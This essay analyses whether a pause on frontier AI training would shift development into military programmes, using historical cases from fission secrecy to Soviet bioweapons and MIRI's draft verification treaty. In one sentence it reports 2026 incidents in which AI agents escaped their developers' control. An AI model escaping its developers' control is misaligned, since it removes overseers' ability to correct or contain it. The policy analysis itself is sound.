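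Companies already own most AI chips. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the private sector's share of computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The rest belonged mostly to governments and universities. The US Department of Energy has announced a machine with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, but the department must share them among many kinds of research.

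The companies also employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models. Much of what these people know is unpublished, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going when thousands of chips develop faults. A new government laboratory with plenty of chips but none of these people could spend a year or more learning it.

### How far could a military get alone?

A military without the companies' models or staff would probably start well behind where the companies had stopped. It could begin with models that anyone can download, but it would need to build data centres and recruit researchers to match the frontier. A pause of a year or two might end before it caught up.

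The military would start in a much better position if it had a copy of the best model's weights. Reinforcement learning and other later stages of training can improve a model without repeating its pretraining. A few hundred skilled people with access to a government supercomputer could begin that work within months. They could make the model better at breaking into computers or planning operations, which are abilities the military wants and many supporters of a pause fear.

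The models could also do some of the research. Reason reported that METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of AI in its own research. A military with the same models would need fewer people than a laboratory did in 2023. It would still need computing power, and perhaps more of it, because AI agents can propose experiments faster than chips can run them.

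Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies used 3 million chips for training and research before a pause, and an exempt military programme gathers 300,000. If progress depended only on the number of chips, the programme would take ten years to do what the companies would have done in one. It might go faster if it dropped the less promising experiments, or slower if researchers with security clearance were scarce. But it could still train one very large model at a time, and training even one would defeat a pause meant to prevent any such model.

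If a pause exempted military contracts, the government could hire the AI companies and use the same staff, chips and weights in a publicly funded programme. The military's own small AI budget is therefore a poor guide to how large that programme could become. Congress would have to decide how much to spend on it.

### Would a pause cause the shift or speed it up?

Military use of AI is already growing, although no pause is in place. GenAI.mil's audience reached 2 million while companies were free to train what they liked, and the January strategy and the NSA's tests of Mythos had nothing to do with restrictions on civilian work. If these activities continued during a pause, they would not count as displacement.

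The United States has no publicly known military programme to train frontier models. Its officials have had little reason to start one, because companies have released better models every few months at their own expense. A long civilian pause would remove that reason to wait. If it also exempted the armed forces, it could prompt a military programme that might otherwise not have started for years, if at all.

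A pause of a few weeks or months would end before the government could recruit a team or build a data centre, so little work would move to the military unless companies continued it under existing contracts. A pause of several years would leave time for both. Work is therefore most likely to move during a long pause, which is also the kind that worries people who fear a pause would become permanent.

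The effect of a pause would also depend on what the government would have done without one. If Aschenbrenner was right that the state would take over by 2028, a pause that began in 2027 would bring the takeover forward by a year at most. If commercial development would have continued into the 2030s, the same pause could be responsible for nearly all of the change. The Pentagon's AI contracts are small, which favours the second view, but they predate the incidents of 2026, when agents escaped their developers' control and Mythos became valuable to the NSA.

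## What do past weapons programmes show about restricted research?

Much restricted research has ended up in secret state programmes, but none of the eight cases in the table is a clear example of a ban on civilian work pushing it into a military programme. War, rivalry or an army's existing plans usually did more than the restriction to move the work.

| Case | What the rule restricted | Where the work went | What moved it |
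|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–45 | Publication of results | From universities to the Manhattan Project | War, and evidence that a bomb was feasible |
| US atomic energy, from 1946 | Private ownership of plants and material, and information | It stayed with the government and its contractors | The war had already moved it |
| German rocketry, 1919–45 | Artillery, then private rocket experiments | Army test sites | The army's wish for a long-range weapon |
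| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | All biological weapons | Institutes that posed as civilian | Rivalry and new science; the treaty added a reason to hide |
| Nuclear tests, from 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground | The treaty |
| US biological weapons, from 1969 | Offensive work | It almost all stopped | No move; the president ended it |
| Swedish nuclear weapons, 1958–72 | Weapon design | Partly into "protection research", then it stopped | The limit on design work |
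| South African nuclear weapons, 1970s–1991 | Foreign supplies of arms and nuclear fuel | It stayed in a secret state programme, then stopped | No move; the government ended it |

### Szilard's plan to withhold fission results

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, which releases energy. If each split also releases enough neutrons to split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction wouldn't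 work and disliked secrecy on principle.

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to help keep further results quiet, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi believed a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

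On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that he might later cable a proposal to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. They then asked the journal to delay publishing them.

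Szilard and his friends cabled a full plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that each discovery had a date and an author, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Niels Bohr also cooperated, though he doubted that the work would stay secret.

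Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he did not expect everyone to keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees supported. If his group kept quiet and others published, it might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French also thought that the Americans had already announced the key result. A news agency had described neutrons seen in Washington in February, but these were a harmless by-product that could not sustain a chain reaction. On about 7 April, after Joliot's final answer, the Columbia physicists gave up and let the journal print their papers.

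Later that month the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. Within weeks, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

Secrecy might not have delayed those programmes for long. Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that once Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer knew about fission, each saw that a chain reaction was possible within about a week of one another. Measuring the neutrons released by fission was harder, and Weart says only a few laboratories could have done it. An agreement among those laboratories to keep their results secret could perhaps have caused a delay of some months, but Germany also had capable physicists.

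### American journals fall silent

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis. He also asked the US government to act, but at a meeting in April an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

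Two results from that spring were especially important. Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could slow neutrons in a reactor without stopping the reaction. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but Columbia's George Pegram took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, the material later used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Turner agreed to withhold his paper.

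Two physicists in California, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of Turner's process in June. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, set up a censorship system. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about, he circulated them to a small committee, and the committee told the editors what to withhold. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates his proposal to April, while Weart puts it at about the start of June. Both describe the system as voluntary.

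The secrecy restricted publication but not research. Fermi kept taking measurements, and Breit's committee let selected researchers read the withheld papers. Szilard himself wanted the experiments to go faster and had been lobbying for government money since 1939. A present-day equivalent would be an AI company that stopped publishing its methods but kept training models, rather than one that paused development.

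Weart suggests that withholding the carbon figure may have affected the war. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The secrecy would have mattered less if, as some later historians think, German army scientists understood that impurities had spoiled the measurement and chose heavy water because pure graphite seemed too expensive.

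### What turned fission into a military programme

Spending on fission research grew gradually after Breit's committee began work in mid-1940 and was still small in late 1941. If secrecy had moved the research into a military programme, spending should have jumped soon after the committee started. The army and navy had provided $6,000 for materials in February 1940. The first contract under a new government research committee, for $40,000, went to Columbia that November. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth a total of about $300,000, according to the Smyth Report, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. Most of the physicists still worked at universities.

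A committee of British physicists concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and American reviewers were coming to the same view. These findings led the US government to expand the work at the end of the year, and censorship had little to do with the decision. Officials announced the reorganised programme just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942. By Ord's figures, the United States spent more than 100 times as much in the last three years of the programme as in the first three. At its peak, the programme employed about one in every thousand Americans.

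Secrecy may even have slowed the American programme. Ord recounts that its head, Lyman Briggs, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of the findings only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that restricting research moves it into military programmes. The physicists who wanted secrecy also wanted state support, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The United States would almost certainly still have built one if journals had published all the research. The case does show that a government at war can take over a field of science within a year once it believes the field will produce a decisive weapon.

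### What Flyorov noticed

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear physics. He rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bomb projects, told the story in a 1995 review of a history by David Holloway in The New York Review of Books. Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

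Soviet leaders had better sources, including information about German work and the British report, which a spy in London had passed to them in October 1941. The head of the secret police, Lavrenty Beria, suspected the report was a trap and did nothing with it at first. Flyorov was also not the first to suggest a bomb. More than a year earlier, when the Americans had been censoring themselves for only a few months, a colleague had proposed a military programme in the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941).

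Stalin ordered a small nuclear project in September 1942. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway estimates that at most about 1,000 people were working on it in early 1945. In 1944 its scientific director, Kurchatov, had pleaded with Beria for more support. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, and by 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners. The missing papers may have helped to start the project, but the bombing of Hiroshima did far more to expand it.

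Publication had helped Soviet physicists too. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that two of them used a paper by Peierls, printed in a British journal, to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. Peierls had wondered whether to publish the paper.

Flyorov guessed correctly, but someone who saw the same silence during an AI pause could guess wrong. Companies would publish little new work whether they had stopped or had moved to secret contracts. A rival government that could not tell the difference might start its own programme even though everyone was obeying the pause.

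### Secrecy after the war

In spring 1946, the US Army wanted to release much of the research that scientists had withheld. APS News (2024) quotes a statement sent to the *Physical Review* that "nearly everyone will agree" much of it could be made public. Turner's paper appeared that April, almost six years late.

Congress meanwhile wrote secrecy into peacetime law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created an Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private research could continue, and the act required the commission to support it and to supply material in quantities too small for a weapon.

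The act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered information on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power. Anything in the category was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even in a private laboratory, until the commission released it. Officials cannot normally classify purely private research, but Congress made an exception for atomic energy and could make a similar one for AI.

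The wartime project already employed many civilian researchers and owned the plants, so the law did not drive those researchers into a military programme. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran the plants under contract. The law even moved control from the army to five civilian commissioners, whom the Senate had to confirm. Officers could object to their decisions through a liaison committee, and the president settled any dispute.

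The work was still largely military. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and more than 1,100 by 1953. The Korean War and rivalry with the Soviet Union explain that growth much better than the ban on private ownership does, since no company had been trying to build its own bombs. Companies that hoped to sell nuclear electricity had to wait until 1954, when Congress let them own reactors under licence.

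Congress expected to revise the law, as the act's opening section shows by saying that any legislation on atomic energy would be "subject to revision from time to time". The ban on private reactors lasted eight years, but the category of restricted data is still in force after 80. The companies could argue that the ban was losing them a market, while secrecy had fewer organised opponents and the weapons it protected still existed.

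The act may also have moved some work abroad by strengthening Britain's decision to build its own bomb, though Britain would probably have made that decision anyway. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, and the act cut Britain off from further information. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British one, which Britain tested in 1952. Before they made that decision, Britain had already approved a reactor to make plutonium, and its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted a British bomb whatever the Americans did.

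### Why the German army took over rocketry

German rocketry in the 1930s is the closest match to the worry that an AI pause would move development into military programmes, because private work closed down while the military programme grew. The usual account traces the programme to the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, which strictly limited Germany's artillery but did not mention rockets, so they offered the army a lawful way to hit distant targets.

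The German army would probably have tested rockets in secret if the Treaty of Versailles had banned them. The treaty forbade Germany to have tanks, military aircraft or poison gas, and the army worked on all three. From the mid-1920s until 1933 it trained pilots, tested tanks and experimented with gas at secret sites in the Soviet Union, with Soviet help. The treaty moved that work abroad. A ban on rockets would still have made it harder to recruit civilians and run tests near Berlin.

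Rockets also interested the public. Amateur groups had formed in the late 1920s, inspired by the idea of space travel, and from 1930 one of them launched small liquid-fuelled rockets from a disused ammunition depot in Berlin. The army's weapons office had begun studying rockets at about the same time. In the summer of 1932 it invited the Berlin group to demonstrate one at an army range, where the rocket went off course and crashed. Despite the failure, the officers were impressed by Wernher von Braun, one of the young men who had built the rocket. He began work for them late that year, aged 20, while studying for a doctorate that the army kept secret.

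The suppression of private work came afterwards, once the Nazis had taken power in 1933 and the army could call on the state to silence its civilian rivals. The authorities arrested at least one experimenter and stopped newspapers from discussing rocketry, and the Berlin group lost its launch site. Private experiments had largely ended by 1935. The amateurs had also been running out of money, because the Depression had left them with few donors. Several of them later joined von Braun at Peenemünde, the research centre on the Baltic coast where the army developed the V-2 missile. Concentration camp prisoners built the V-2, and Germany fired it at London and other cities from September 1944.

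The army already had a rocket programme when it closed down private research to protect its secrecy and its monopoly. An outsider who saw civilian rocketry stop in 1935, and later learned that the army was doing the same work with some of the same people, might have wrongly concluded that the restriction had pushed the research into the military. The restriction did help the army, since rocket engineers who wanted to keep working had almost nowhere else to go.

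A government with a classified AI programme might therefore support a civilian pause for reasons unrelated to safety. It could hire researchers whose civilian work had stopped, and companies would no longer be in a position to reveal how advanced the work had become. In that case, who asked for the restriction and whether they would be exempt would be better evidence of their motives than their safety arguments.

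### How the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme among civilian institutes

R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, which opposed the 2023 open letter on AI, argued that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them. It is right about the breach. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write it, and expanded its programme within two years of signing.

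The Soviet armed forces had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, senior biologists persuaded the leadership that new genetic engineering techniques could produce more dangerous germs. The government created Biopreparat, which claimed to develop vaccines and other medical products. It did make some, but many of its institutes also worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. According to defectors, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people by the late 1980s.

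The convention probably does more to explain why the Soviet programme was disguised than why it expanded. Soviet leaders believed that the new biology had military value, and many of them doubted that the United States had given up its own weapons. Both reasons would have applied without a treaty. After 1972, however, open military institutes would have invited awkward questions, while a pharmaceutical organisation could buy equipment and hire young scientists without attracting much attention.

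The Biological Weapons Convention restricted the military but left civilian biology free, so the Soviet Union hid military work among civilian institutes. With an AI pause, people fear the opposite, that civilian development would move into military programmes. A pause that bound companies but exempted the armed forces would give a government no reason to hide military work in civilian institutes. A treaty that also bound the armed forces might give it one, particularly if the treaty still allowed civilian research in large data centres.

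The Soviet Union kept most of this secret for about 15 years. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, because the convention did not provide for inspections. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

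### Nuclear tests after 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the clearest example of a restriction that moved work, because it still allowed underground tests. After signing it, the United States and the Soviet Union tested only underground, and each carried out more tests than it had before. The United States carried out about 700 of its 1,030 tests after signing, and the Soviet Union nearly 500 of its 715.

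American laboratories already knew how to test underground, having contained a nuclear explosion there in 1957 and carried out dozens of underground tests in 1962. Some testing would probably have moved underground without the treaty, to avoid fallout and to hide the results from foreign aircraft that sampled the air. But atmospheric tests were often easier and suited the largest weapons, so the treaty must account for much of the shift.

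The negotiators knowingly allowed underground tests to reach an agreement. They had tried to ban these tests too, but could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow. President John F. Kennedy then promised the Senate a vigorous programme of underground testing, which helped to win over military leaders who might otherwise have opposed the treaty.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved nuclear testing underground. This greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had worried the public most, but did little to slow the arms race. Whether the treaty failed depends on which of those results people had wanted. A cap on AI training runs could have a similarly mixed result. If it applied only to runs above a certain size, laboratories would put more effort into improving models in ways the cap allowed. The cap could prevent the most dangerous systems or only change how developers built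 them.

### Programmes that governments gave up

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins three months later. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War and had stockpiled several. A government review found that they were of little extra use to a country that already had nuclear weapons, and that they might appeal to states that could not afford a nuclear arsenal. Public anger about chemical weapons and their use in Vietnam added to the pressure on Nixon.

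The army destroyed its germ weapons and kept a smaller programme to develop vaccines and other defences. In 1971 Nixon announced that the main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland would become a centre for cancer research. The army's former weapons plant in Arkansas became a federal laboratory for studying toxic chemicals. These conversions gave some of the scientists other work, but many lost their jobs.

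In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had broken the order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. A mid-level official had apparently made the decision. The breach was small in scale but serious. It is the main one to come to light, and nothing suggests that the United States secretly rebuilt an offensive programme.

Sweden took longer to decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Its defence research institute began studying them in 1945, and by the mid-1950s the head of the armed forces openly wanted them. The governing Social Democrats were divided. In 1958 the government refused to pay for weapon design but allowed "protection research", meaning studies of how to defend the country against a nuclear attack. Scientists learned a good deal about building a bomb through this research. The limit had moved some of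 the work into a permitted category, and few outsiders could check whether it had crossed from defence into weapon design.

Even so, the Swedish programme shrank and then ended. Military leaders came to prefer aircraft and other conventional weapons, which would have competed with a bomb for money. Sweden also relied on American nuclear fuel and expected some American help if the Soviet Union attacked. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended its remaining plutonium research in 1972. The permitted research had kept the option of a bomb open for about ten years, but by the end few people in government wanted to build one.

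South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its programme began in the early 1970s, officially to study explosions for mining and construction. The United States cut off nuclear fuel, and the United Nations imposed an arms embargo in 1977. That August a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and foreign pressure made South Africa cancel its plans to use it. The programme continued in secret, and by 1989 the country had six bombs.

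President F. W. de Klerk then ordered the government to dismantle South Africa's nuclear bombs. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and he wanted to end the country's isolation. His government may also have preferred not to leave the bombs to its successor. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. International inspectors examined its records and sites and found no sign that it had kept any weapons.

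Outside pressure slowed South Africa's programme but did not stop it. All three programmes ended when leaders decided the weapons were no longer worth having. None of these governments had to give up something it considered essential, but American and Chinese officials might think an AI treaty would require them to.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Ord warns that the atomic bomb is an imperfect guide to later technologies. He pointed out in 2022 that AI was not itself a weapon, that the world was not on the brink of total war, and that companies were likely to play a larger part in developing AI than they had in the bomb. In most of the table's cases, the work was for weapons or belonged to a state from early on. The main exceptions, amateur rocketry and the fission research of 1939, had no product to sell.

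Frontier AI is a business with hundreds of millions of users. If companies stopped releasing better models, customers and investors would notice at once, whereas nobody outside physics noticed when journals stopped publishing fission research in 1940. Thousands of engineers would need new jobs, and rival governments could see where many of them went. A military takeover would therefore be harder to keep entirely secret than it was in 1942. Researchers would also have an alternative to military work, since a pause on training would still let them build products with existing models.

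But the same industry could make a takeover faster. The Manhattan Project had to build its factories before it could produce material for a bomb. According to Ord, building the plant took 89 per cent of the money the project spent on gaseous diffusion, its main method of separating uranium. An AI programme could start with data centres, trained staff and working models that companies had already paid for. It could also expand through contracts, as the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge did, with little visible change in who did the work.

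The cases also differ in what the military wanted before the restriction began. Restrictions moved work most clearly when they applied to a military that was already determined to do it, as with German pilot training in the 1920s and nuclear tests after 1963. No restriction on civilians in the eight cases gave a military an ambition it had not had before. The Pentagon wants the best models but has not publicly tried to train them, because companies do that for it. No case in the table shows what a military does when it depends on a civilian supplier and that supplier is legally required to stop.

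The record also leaves out any programme that is still secret. Historians know about Biopreparat because insiders defected and the Soviet Union collapsed, and about South Africa's bombs because de Klerk announced them. An undiscovered military programme could have taken over restricted civilian work, so the absence of a clear case in the table is weaker evidence than it looks.

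## What would it take to stop a pause from moving work into secret programmes?

If a pause exempts the armed forces, work can move into military programmes legally, and inspectors would find no violation. To prevent this, the pause would have to bind governments as well as companies, and governments would need a way to check on each other. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme partly because the treaty it was breaking had no inspections. A frontier training run should be easier to find because it needs far more equipment than a biological weapons laboratory.

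### What a large training run needs

A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days would need about 29,000 chips if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing power. At that rate, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly what 33,000 American homes use.

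A 40-megawatt site needs a purpose-built building and either a strong grid connection or its own power plant. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Buying the chips creates sales records. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same 100 days needs only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, and from outside, its site would look like any small data centre.

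Scher and colleagues think, based on judgement rather than testing, that sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A government would probably also attract attention if it hired many frontier AI specialists for a secret project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But a pause would make thousands of people change jobs at once, so a few hundred moving into government work might be less conspicuous than usual.

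Outward signs show where chips are but not what they are being used for. Most large data centres would stay open during a pause to run existing models, and they would look the same in satellite images as data centres training a prohibited model.

### Fewer chips each year

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) gives estimates of this saving from threefold to sixtyfold a year. He works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty. Matthew Barnett, who defined an indefinite pause, is a different person. The table applies the lowest and highest rates to the example, keeping the 100 days and chip speed fixed.

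| Years of progress | Chips needed at threefold a year | Power needed at threefold a year | Chips needed at sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 40 MW | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 14 MW | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 8 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.5 MW | 1 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.2 MW | 1 |

At the slower rate, the number of chips falls to about 1,000 after three years and below 100 after a little more than five. At the faster rate, it falls below 100 in about 17 months. Nobody has shown that the faster rate could continue for several years, and both estimates come from a period of free research and heavy spending, both of which a pause would reduce. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that inventing the network design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

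Governments could respond by lowering the cap and inspecting smaller clusters every year. They could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, and Peter Barnett thinks they would probably have to if they wanted a pause to last more than a few months. Inspectors would then have to supervise researchers as well as machines.

### What inspectors would check under the MIRI draft

The draft treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval.

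People could still run existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. This limit matters most for a military that has a copy of a company's model. At the speed in the example, reaching 10^23 FLOP in 100 days takes only about 29 chips.

Within 120 days, each government would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even if it ran faster than the example assumes. They admit that clusters this small would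 be hard to find.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry will add to the number of factories they would need to monitor.

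At registered sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so network traffic can help inspectors tell the two apart. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, install tamper-proof cameras, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If these methods gave too little assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

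Some breaches would be discovered only if an insider reported them. The draft protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report hidden chips or prohibited research, along with their families. It cancels any secrecy agreement that would silence them and requires member states to offer them asylum.

### How the draft would treat military sites

A defence ministry or intelligence agency with a large enough cluster would also have to show that it was not training prohibited models. For sensitive sites, the treaty's technical body could agree to use more automatic instruments, give foreign inspectors less access and protect secrets more strongly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might consider these arrangements unfair.

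Under the proposed treaty, a government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The treaty's executive council would have to approve the request unanimously, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. If the council approved, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

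The veto might be needed to get both countries to sign, and using it would arouse suspicion. But it leaves the draft weakest against a secret programme run by one of the two countries most able to build one. To compensate, the draft lets both countries use their satellites and intelligence services to check on each other, and forbids members to interfere with those checks.

A government without a secret programme would also have to prove that it didn't have one, which would be very hard if it refused to let inspectors into its military data centres. Peter Barnett suggests satellite images, analysis of power supplies and records of chip purchases as partial substitutes for inspections. Scher and colleagues add that even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips from a supplier that keeps records.

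Rival governments have accepted close monitoring of military sites before. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh the larger vehicles that left, and x-ray some of them, but could not go inside the plants. A data centre is harder to monitor from the gate, because a trained model can be sent out over a cable.

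### What is ready to use

Governments could already find the largest data centres, track new chips from the factory and confirm that a site had switched its chips off. They could not yet rely on remote devices to check what running chips were doing. Peter Barnett wrote in June 2026 that these devices had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by a state. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the best versions would take two to five years to develop, though cruder ones might be ready within months. Until such devices were reliable, inspectors would have to work on site or owners would have to turn off their chips, and turning them off would also deprive people of existing models.

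Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. A model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so if running it were dangerous, inspectors would have to supervise very small clusters. The MIRI plan therefore depends on stopping before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. Peter Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could do much of the research needed to build a more dangerous one.

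Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 did not obviously meet that description. That judgement now looks doubtful, given METR's findings about AI's role in Anthropic's research. The draft would let everyone, including armed forces, run the models that exist when it takes effect.

### Would lasting enforcement need a police state?

Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose both objected in 2023 that a pause strong enough to last would need dangerous powers. Barnett expected falling costs to undermine any ban. He also thought that better training methods came mostly from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping their development would mean policing what people normally consider free speech. The powers would have to be global, because a single country outside the pause could defeat it, and forcing every country to join might mean war.

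Barnett illustrated where this could lead by quoting a scenario by Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers respond to suspicious behaviour. Belrose considered permanent global tyranny a catastrophe comparable to those a pause is meant to prevent.

Barnett also expected the effects to outlast the pause. He noted that East and West Germans had similar political cultures before the country's division but still voted differently decades after reunification. The comparison is persuasive only if enforcement reaches into most people's lives, as the East German state did but data centre inspections would not.

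PauseAI argues that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of chips tightly enough to deny them to uncooperative states. It thinks that groups without state backing could not secretly train human-level AI until at least a decade after large companies were able to. It also wants to pause work on better algorithms, but concedes that this would be harder to enforce because software is harder to trace than hardware. Its argument is therefore most convincing for the first decade.

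Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of the powers in their draft, and propose to limit this through shared international control, narrow legal authority and openness about how officials use it. They also note that American regulators already station two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector present. Monitoring a few chip makers and a limited number of data centres is much narrower than monitoring a population.

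Scher and colleagues also think that having no treaty would be more dangerous, because they expect that between one and ten people would then control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. This argument is much less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away or would be widely shared.

The draft covers people as well as machines. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The number of people affected would depend on how broadly officials defined the group. The leading companies have 5,000 technical staff, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the subject.

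Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, and they propose restricting research partly to make such monitoring unnecessary. If the research restrictions failed, governments would have to either monitor ordinary computers or give up the pause. The MIRI reply is therefore strong for a pause of a few years, but Matthew Barnett's objection becomes stronger with every year of algorithmic progress.

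### When would a government choose to comply?

A treaty needs less enforcement if its members want to comply. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to show when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first but brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs both states an amount called C. The key condition for a moratorium is that governments believe C is large compared with the benefits of winning.

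As a simplified example with invented odds, suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser of the race gets nothing. If both race or neither does, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but if only one races, its chance rises to 80 per cent.

If its rival pauses, a state's expected payoff from pausing too is 0.5. Its expected payoff from racing is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or 0.68 − 0.12C, where C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. Pausing is better for the state if C is more than 1.5.

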